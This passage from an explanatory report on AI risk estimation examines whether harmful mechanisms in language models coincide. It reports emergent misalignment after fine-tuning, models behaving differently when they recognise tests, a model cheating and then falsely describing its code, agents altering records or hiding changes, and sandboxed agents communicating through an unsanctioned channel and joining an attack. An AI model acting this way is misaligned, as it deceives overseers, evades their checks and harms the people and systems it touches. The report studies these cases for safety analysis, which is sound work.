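To find out whether multiplying is safe, researchers have to count how often mechanisms coincide. Interventions can then help to explain the coincidences. A suitable experiment would have three steps:

1. Collect inputs on which a suspected rare condition holds, along with a sample of ordinary inputs. In each group, count how often the mechanisms are active separately and together.
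2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the joint probability, weighting each group by how common it is in deployment.
3. Clamp the suspected shared cause, which means holding its activation at a fixed value, and count the coincidences again.

The first step can mislead a researcher who tests only inputs with the hidden condition. In the running example, each mechanism is active on 90% of those inputs, and all three are active on 72.9% of them, which is exactly 0.9³, so the mechanisms look independent. The joint frequency exceeds the product of the separate frequencies only when they are measured on the whole population.

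Coincidences are much easier to find by testing inputs that have the condition. All three mechanisms would be active on about 365 of 500 such inputs, but probably on none of 500 random inputs. The 95% upper bound on the rate among inputs with the condition would be about 76%. If 1 input in 10,000 has the condition, then using that bound, these inputs contribute at most 7.6 × 10^-5 to the joint probability.

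If the 500 inputs produced no coincidences, the rule of 3 would give an upper bound of 0.6% for inputs with the condition. Those inputs would then contribute at most 6 × 10^-7 to the joint probability. This is 10,000 times lower than the bound from 500 random inputs, but still 600 times the product of the separate probabilities. Lowering the limit on their contribution to 10^-9 would take 300,000 inputs with the condition and no coincidences. The researcher would also need a bound for all the other inputs. If 10,000 ordinary inputs produced no coincidences, that bound would be 3 × 10^-4, far larger than the limit for the tested condition.

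In the third step, the researcher clamps the feature that represents the hidden condition at its normal "off" value. If that feature is the shared cause, each mechanism's overall frequency should fall by only about 9%, while the frequency of all three being active together should fall by a factor of nearly 100,000. Each mechanism should still respond to the unrelated inputs that normally activate it. If those responses also disappear, the clamp has probably damaged the model instead of removing a shared cause. Switching the feature on in ordinary inputs should make all three mechanisms active together about 73% of the time.

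The ablation studies suggest some controls. Xu compared each group of heads with random groups of the same size, and Gong and colleagues compared theirs with other heads whose removal did similar damage. A researcher could likewise clamp unrelated features and check that the coincidences remain. Clamping the suspected cause at several values it takes on real inputs would reduce the risk of unnatural activations and show whether the response is gradual. If clamping it makes no difference, ablating each mechanism would show whether one activates the others directly.

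If the excess disappears when the researcher clamps the suspected cause, that is good evidence that the cause accounts for the observed coincidences, but it doesn't make the original product correct. Nobody clamps the cause in deployment, so the joint probability there is still 7.3 × 10^-5, not 10^-9. The result supports multiplying only within each case, with the cause present or absent, and then averaging over the cases as in the commuter example. Self-repair adds uncertainty, because components that adjust to the clamp could reduce the coincidences for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause.

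The experiment also can't rule out conditions that nobody thought to include. If a second condition occurred on 1 input in a million and always activated all three mechanisms, it would add 10^-6 to the joint probability, a thousand times the product. A sample of 10,000 ordinary inputs would have a 1% chance of including an input with that condition.

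## Shared causes of harmful behaviour observed in language models

Experiments on large language models have found several conditions that raise or lower the rates of many kinds of harmful behaviour together. Most of these experiments compare average rates, showing that one version of a model misbehaves more often than another on each of several tests. They seldom measure how often the behaviours, or the mechanisms behind them, occur on the same input, which determines whether their probabilities can safely be multiplied.

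### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's test produced a single overall rate of misaligned answers, so it can't show which behaviours rose together.

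Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on each of 13 datasets. Most of the datasets consisted of bad answers on one subject, such as law or car repair. They then tested the resulting 104 models on up to 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each behaviour, leaving out prompts on the subject a model was trained on. Two other language models graded the answers.

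The table gives approximate rates for three of the eight models. The second figure in each pair is the original model's rate plus the average change over the 13 datasets.

| Behaviour | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to human oversight | 0% → 46% | 0% → 35% | 0% → 7% |
| Abusive content | 2% → 65% | 0.5% → 31% | 5% → 10% |
| Dangerous content | 10% → 68% | 8% → 34% | 3% → 6% |
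| Discrimination | 10% → 73% | 12% → 42% | 2% → 3% |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 8% → 25% | 7% → 14% | 4% → 4% |
| Flattery and caving in to the user | 20% → 56% | 19% → 29% | 6% → 7% |
| False factual claims | 31% → 81% | 18% → 52% | 23% → 23% |
| Deception | 58% → 85% | 46% → 70% | 70% → 83% |

The content of the bad answers caused most of this. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. On average, the bad answers moved a behaviour 23% of the way from its original rate to 100%, while the good answers moved it 2% in the other direction.

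To find out how far the eight behaviours changed together, they divided the variation in the changes into shares s₁ to s₈ along eight uncorrelated directions. The effective number of directions is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²),

which is 8 if all the shares are equal and 1 if a single direction accounts for everything. The answer was 1.63. One direction had 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours increased along it. Because they had first subtracted each dataset's average, this direction mainly reflects differences between models. A model that picked up more of one behaviour than the others did also tended to pick up more of the rest.

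This is good evidence that the average rates rose together, but the experiment didn't measure how often the behaviours occurred on the same inputs. Each behaviour had its own prompts, and the graders checked each answer only for the behaviour its prompt was meant to test. If two behaviours each rise from 0 to 30% on the same set of inputs, the Fréchet bounds allow them to coincide on anywhere from none to 30% of those inputs.

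A joint rise in the rates of harmful behaviours still matters to anyone who relies on old measurements. Multiplying the original rates of Ministral's abusive, dangerous and discriminatory answers gives about 0.02%, while multiplying the rates after fine-tuning gives 32%, or 1,800 times as much. If all the figures came from one set of prompts, the new product could be too low by at most a factor of about two, because the three behaviours can't occur together more often than the rarest of them, which now occurs on 65% of prompts. Nearly all the error in the old estimate would therefore come from not knowing about the fine-tuning.

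Uncertainty about the model has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that bad training data has affected a model. Two behaviours each occur on 30% of inputs if the data has affected the model and on 0.1% if it hasn't. They are independent in either case, so multiplying their probabilities would be correct if the analyst knew which case applied. Averaged over both cases, each behaviour has a probability of 0.4%, and the product is 1.6 × 10^-5. The average probability that both occur on the same input is 9 × 10^-4, which is 57 times higher.

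Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after fine-tuning varies across questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Some questions are therefore more likely than others to lead to a bad answer, just as some inputs were harder than others for the independently written programs. The paper's alignment scores don't show whether the same questions make several different kinds of bad answer more likely, but if they do, those kinds will occur together more often than the product of their separate probabilities predicts.

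### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, and in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning then contained references to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

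They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and recorded which features became more active on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning. They then tested the 1,000 with the largest increases by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations at every token. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, the strongest was one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The average change in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

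Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to up to 62%, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions from models before fine-tuning makes them misaligned, and compares interventions on those directions with random controls. The shared cause therefore seems to exist in ordinary models, and fine-tuning strengthens it.

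Steering tests whether a feature can cause misbehaviour, but these results are all average rates from experiments that steered the model by the same amount on every prompt. They don't show how often the feature becomes that active by itself. In the shock model, steering gives a rough estimate of p, the chance that the shared cause triggers each behaviour, but researchers would need real messages to estimate μ, how often the cause occurs.

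Nobody has published that estimate, but μ isn't zero. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. If, purely for illustration, 1 message in 10,000 activated the feature strongly enough to produce each of three harmful behaviours with probability 0.62, the feature would act like the hidden condition in the running example. All three behaviours would then occur together on 2.4 messages in 100,000.

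Some attempts to remove emergent misalignment may create a rare condition of this kind. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which common remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers. A tester who sampled ordinary prompts would measure a low rate of each harmful behaviour and see no sign that the behaviours shared a cause.

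A shared cause can also become stronger before behaviour changes. In Wang's models, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. It also reports that stopping training early usually prevents the effect. Domingues found changes in seven of eight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, and no clear relationship with size. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues's models trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight original questions,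 although their rate of discrimination had clearly risen.

The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. Wang reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% with only about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast repair at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. A dependence estimate from one fine-tuned model could therefore be wrong for another whose training data differed only in some minor way.

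### Evaluation awareness

Some models can tell when they are being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. This could lead a misaligned model to pass several tests for the same reason, so the tests' failures may not be independent. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each of which fails to catch a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five tests miss the model with probability 10^-5. If half of each test's failures happen because the model recognises the whole set of tests and behaves well throughout, all five miss it with probability 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

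Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, including the reports it releases with new models, called system cards. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) summarises the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that the card barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

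Researchers can also test this by steering, which here means suppressing a model's representations of being tested and seeing which kinds of misbehaviour increase. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the model's system card, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model), but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports "modest increases" in the same two measures and limited effects elsewhere. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses.

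Two measures rose together in both 2026 models, but they are closely related, since both involve going along with a person who wants something harmful. The results give little support to the idea that evaluation awareness suppresses every kind of misbehaviour at once. They also compare average rates, so they don't show whether two kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the same conversation.

The Opus 4.6 card offers another explanation for the increase. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also do this with real requests, and suppressing the thought would remove a useful safeguard. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to check. The small effects on other measures are also hard to interpret, because he reports that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness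 of it.

Changing the input avoids the problem of incomplete steering. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one behaviour in one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. In some of the runs where Fable 5.2 cheated, it also described its code falsely, as one would expect if the false description hides the cheating. However, peralice doesn't give the counts needed to compare how often the two behaviours occurred together with the product of their separate rates.

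Evaluation awareness also limits what researchers can learn about whether mechanisms are independent by counting how often they occur together. If most test inputs look like tests to the model, the counts will miss any shared cause that operates only when the model treats a situation as real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

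### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running in separate, supposedly isolated sandboxes attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with Greenblatt, who describes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 joined the attack.

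Suppose an analyst had estimated beforehand that each agent had a 10% chance of joining such an attack. If the agents acted independently, about 120 of the 1,200 would join, and almost always between 90 and 150. But the average would also be about 10% if 700 agents joined in one run out of six and none joined in the other five. An analyst who knew only the probability for a single agent couldn't tell which case applied, and only the second includes a large attack.

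These agents were copies of a model, not mechanisms within one, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often mechanisms coincide. Unlike the commuters in the railway example, who never affected each other, agents that exchange messages can change one another's behaviour. Fixing the shared conditions, such as the model and the task, would therefore not make their actions independent. An analyst would also need to know how likely an agent is to join in once others have.

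### Behaviours that vary separately

Several results are evidence against a single cause of all harmful behaviour. In Domingues's experiments, deception and help with weapons followed the general pattern least closely. Deception rose by 12 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, while four of the other behaviours changed by at most slightly more than one point. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours.

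Fine-tuning can increase sycophancy in one setting but not another. Fine-tuned models became much more likely to agree with a user's political views, but no more likely to abandon an answer when the user asked whether they were sure. The persona features also have different effects. In GPT-4o, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

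Training a model to behave well can also have narrow effects. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on good health advice, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers to general questions, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic mentions substantial progress on its original blackmail tests but also describes other failures, such as agents that alter records or hide a code change. This is weaker evidence because the improvement and the failures may come from different models.

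These findings suggest it is more plausible that several causes each link a few behaviours than that one cause links them all. If so, using a single beta factor for every mechanism in a model would overestimate the risk of some combinations and underestimate the risk of others. Multiplying the separate probabilities can still underestimate the risk, because when events are rare, even a tiny beta factor can contribute more than the product does. A shared cause that small would be almost impossible to detect in experiments that compare average rates.

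## Estimating joint risk without assuming independence

To avoid assuming independence, an analyst can report a range, add a term for shared causes, estimate the probability of the harmful output directly, or prove a limit on it. Each method takes more work than multiplying marginal probabilities or gives a less definite answer.

### Reporting a range

The table gives the results for the running example, in which harm occurs when three mechanisms are active together. In every row, each mechanism is active on 1 input in 1,000.

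| Assumption about dependence | All three active | Compared with the product | Harmful outputs in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (the product) | 10^-9 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.3 | 7.9 × 10^-7 | 790 | 2,000 |
| Beta factor of 5% | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Hidden condition on 1 input in 10,000 | 7.3 × 10^-5 | 73,000 | 182,000 |
| None (the ceiling) | 10^-3 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 million |

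Only the ceiling follows from the marginal probabilities alone. The three rows above it use illustrative parameters, so they aren't forecasts for any real model.

If developers can tolerate a behaviour on 1 input in 1,000, the ceiling is enough and they can ignore dependence. For a catastrophe, the ceiling is far too high, and requiring more mechanisms lowers it only if a new one is rarer than all the others. To bring it down to 10^-12, researchers would have to show that a single mechanism is active on only one input in a trillion, which is as hard to measure as the catastrophe itself.

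Counting how often pairs of mechanisms coincide narrows the range and takes fairly little compute. Under the hidden condition, a test of a million inputs would lower the upper bound to about 10^-4, allowing for sampling error. But even if the analyst can justify using the product as the lower bound, the two bounds would still differ by five orders of magnitude.

### Adding a term for a shared cause

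In the beta-factor formula from nuclear engineering, β is the fraction of each mechanism's activations that have a cause shared with the other two. If β is zero, the probability that all three are active is the product, 10^-9. A β of 0.01% gives 10^-7, and a β of 1% gives 10^-5. Once β is well above one in a million, this probability is nearly proportional to β, so estimates of β that differ tenfold give risk estimates that differ almost tenfold.

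No data yet establish the value of β for the mechanisms in a language model, but an analyst can still use the formula to calculate how large β could be before a safety claim fails.

The Alignment Research Center's three predicates each hold for one input in a million. If a developer wants no more than one catastrophe a year on a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, the joint probability must be at most 1.1 × 10^-12. The product of the three probabilities, 10^-18, easily meets this target. With a shared cause, β must be below about 1.1 in a million to meet it. To support that by observation, the developer would need about 2.7 million inputs on which one predicate held, none of which satisfied the other two. Collecting these from ordinary traffic would take three years.

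Uncertainty about β raises the estimate too. The shared term is proportional to β, so its expected size depends on the analyst's average β, weighted by probability. An analyst who is 90% sure that the mechanisms in the running example share no cause, but gives a 10% chance to a β of 5%, should put the joint probability at about 5 × 10^-6, which is 5,000 times the product.

### Sampling the harmful output itself

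Researchers can avoid the question of how mechanisms combine by estimating the probability of the harmful output as a whole. In importance sampling, they draw answers from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the model they are testing. For a prompt c, they draw k answers x₁ to x_k from the proposal and calculate

(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c).

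Here h is 1 if a judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the tested model's probability of giving that answer, and q is the proposal's.

Suppose the tested model gives harmful answers with probability 10^-6, and the proposal gives the same harmful answers in the same proportions with probability 0.1. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 10^-5. A thousand samples from the proposal would contain about 100 of them, and the estimate would be 100 × 10^-5 / 1,000, or 10^-6.

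This formula does not assume that mechanisms are independent. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of each token's conditional probability given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The tested model calculates these probabilities with all its mechanisms running, so they already include any dependence between the mechanisms.

Angell and colleagues checked the method against counts from 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to the counts. Across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested with harmless but leading questions. The reduction in samples was largest where bad answers were rarest.

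The counts provide only a limited check on the smallest estimates. When the true probability is 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), counting among 10,000 answers typically narrows it only to between 0.05% and 0.18%. When it is 1 in 100,000, the count will usually be zero, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison.

Each estimate also covers only the answers to one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to get past safeguards. For one request, which asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 5 × 10^-12. For the most dangerous rewording, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^-3, 300 million times as high.

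If a common cause depends on something in the prompt, such as convincing evidence that the year is 2032, researchers who test only prompts without that feature will miss the cause however many answers they draw. They can also miss a type of harmful answer that the proposal seldom gives. If the tested model gives it with probability 10^-4 and the proposal with 10^-6, 500 samples from the proposal have only a 0.05% chance of including it. The estimates would still be right on average, but nearly every individual one would be too low. The judge can also fail, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect.

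*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from computational chemistry to sample whole texts. The method takes a text the model has written, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme texts. It repeats this many times, varying how strongly the rule favours them, then combines the results and corrects for this bias to recover the model's original probabilities.

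Dorman and colleagues tried this method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and measured how hard its continuations of one opening were to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with about the same number. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100%. They therefore think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, but no more precise than that.

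The distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, which they link to the dependence between successive tokens. Many of the least readable texts repeated the same syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of these texts a high probability. Once such a loop starts, each repetition makes another more likely. Multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens would therefore greatly underestimate the loop's probability.

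Dorman and colleagues' main results cover a single opening, and they leave the variety of users' prompts to future work. Their method also works best with a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Readability is such a score, but harm is absent from nearly every text, so researchers would need a substitute score that rises before harm appears. A substitute chosen with known causes in mind may not respond to an unknown cause.

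### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

To estimate the risk in deployment, researchers also need to know how often dangerous prompts arrive. Jones and colleagues address this by measuring, for each query in a small test, the probability p that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

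ln(fraction of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In a test of 1,000 queries, those ten are the top 1%, and the extended line predicts the score that only 1 query in 100,000 would exceed.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

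About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a bell curve fitted to all the scores. In forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given danger level, the bell curve was wrong by three to four orders of magnitude on average, and the line by less than one. The bell curve mostly reflected typical cases, as did the correlations that rating agencies took from ordinary years.

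These forecasts require no assumption about mechanisms, but they assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. They also assume that the ten highest scores already belong to the tail that determines the later risk. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 has a hidden condition that makes a harmful answer likely. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these, in which case the researchers would fit the line to queries that are risky for other reasons. Among 100,000 later queries, about ten would have the condition. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kind of query, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

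Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast with a simpler formula. If F is the fraction of test queries with a risk no higher than some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n.

Raising F to the power n also assumes independence, this time between queries. Real queries can cluster, for example when users copy a successful jailbreak from one another. For the same overall frequency of dangerous queries, the formula would then overstate the chance of at least one and understate the chance of many at once.

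Angell and colleagues tested the forecasts on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, and the forecasts matched the results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. This made the test easier than predicting the risk from new kinds of request.

### Proving a limit

A proof that covers every input holds regardless of how the mechanisms depend on one another. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on very small, single-layer transformers whose task was to pick the largest of several numbers. The researchers turned an explanation of how the model worked into a program that calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the model's weights. The more they understood about the model, the less computation the proof required.

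A proof has to assume that each part the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible, and these worst-case errors compound from one part to the next. The paper identifies this as a key obstacle and suggests relaxing the guarantee to cover typical cases instead of the worst case. That would mean returning to estimates like those of the Alignment Research Center and relying on the assumptions behind them.

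A limit on accuracy also has to be extremely tight to be useful for estimating rare harm. If researchers prove that a model is right on at least 99% of inputs, it could still fail on 1 in 100. That is ten times the ceiling in the running example, and that ceiling requires no proof about the model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) mentions later work on compact proofs and treats them as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Grading explanations is useful, but it is a different task from certifying that a large model is safe.

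*BEAVER* (2025) describes an algorithm that calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's answer to a given prompt meets a requirement. The algorithm treats the possible answers as a branching tree. At each step, it runs the model once to extend one unfinished answer by every possible next token, and records the probability of reaching each new branch. The lower bound is the total probability of finished answers known to meet the requirement, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything unresolved. The interval between them starts at 0 to 1 and can only narrow.

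For rare harm, this interval has the same weakness as the Fréchet bounds. To prove that a harmful answer has probability below 10^-9, the algorithm would have to resolve all but a billionth of the total probability, which is hard because a long answer can branch at every token. The proof would also apply only to that prompt, so it would not cover a common cause that depends on other wording.

A loose limit can still be useful alongside an estimate. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the nuclear industry combines probabilistic analysis with deterministic analysis, in which engineers examine a deliberately limited set of accidents without assigning them probabilities.

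### Whether safety techniques fail together

Developers commonly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both endorse the idea. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability 10^-10 if their failures were independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always failed together.

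To see which is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- extreme or sudden gains in capability
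- a model that pretends early in training to share its developers' goals
- emergent misalignment
- tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform
- dangerous generalisation from the training.

Other combinations overlap less. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers change a model's internal activations. These two techniques share only the last condition, which threatens six of the seven.

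Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. The joint probability of failure also depends on how likely the shared failure condition is and how often each technique fails when it occurs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a condition under which each of the ten techniques fails with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Each technique could still have an overall failure probability of 0.1, but all ten would fail together with probability 1.7%. That is well below the 10% expected if the techniques always failed together, but about 170 million times the probability obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

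### How AI risk assessments combine their estimates

Developers' safety frameworks usually don't state a probability of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe the typical approach as a set of "if-then" rules, in which a test result that shows a dangerous capability triggers certain safeguards. They propose calculating the risk instead, and they model nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage.

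An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so Murray and colleagues start from the chain rule. They simplify it by asking experts for the probability of each step given only that the previous step succeeded and the AI system's score on a test of hacking skills. They argue that this is equivalent to the full chain rule because the attack fails if any step fails.

That reason isn't enough by itself. In the running example, harm also requires all three mechanisms, but conditioning each one only on the one before gives

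0.001 × 0.0818 × 0.0818 ≈ 6.7 × 10^-6,

which is 11 times too low. The simplification is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as in an attack where each step becomes possible only after the last. Murray and colleagues say, however, that their steps need not be in the order in which an attacker carries them out. Including the test score helps, because an AI system's skill is a common cause of success at several steps. They also take all the numbers in each simulation from the same expert, which preserves any tendency of that expert to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

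They combine the probabilities with a formula for independent events when any one of several techniques is enough for a step. This is less worrying, because positive dependence between the alternatives makes the formula overestimate the step's probability of success.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, and recommends copulas when analysts can't identify the cause. For simplicity, it leaves the more advanced methods out of the cyber example. It also notes that the calculation ignores any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

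Ignoring that link can make the estimate too low. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 10 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success each, or 100 attempts a year with a 10% chance each. Multiplying the averages gives 3.0 successful attacks a year, but the true average is 5.1. The paper also warns that its estimates probably understate the total risk when damage is very unevenly distributed, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

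In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of calculating risk from components. They argue that engineers can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers because they know how the parts connect, but nobody can yet divide a modern neural network into parts this way. Their framework asks assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to document the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement.

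Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they don't protect against a mistaken assumption of independence. In the running example, the product and the result with the hidden condition differ by nearly five orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to look for interactions between pairs of a system's characteristics, such as its skills and access. For groups of three or more, they recommend working from a catalogue of known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to check. The catalogue would not include a common cause that nobody has imagined.

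For connected chains of events, they suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with a conditional probability for each event given those that directly influence it. These networks can include common causes, but the number of probabilities grows quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no influences can require 1,024 of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers for these networks, and that simpler models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

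A paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts finds no agreement on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, so developers are left to decide how to treat dependence between mechanisms.
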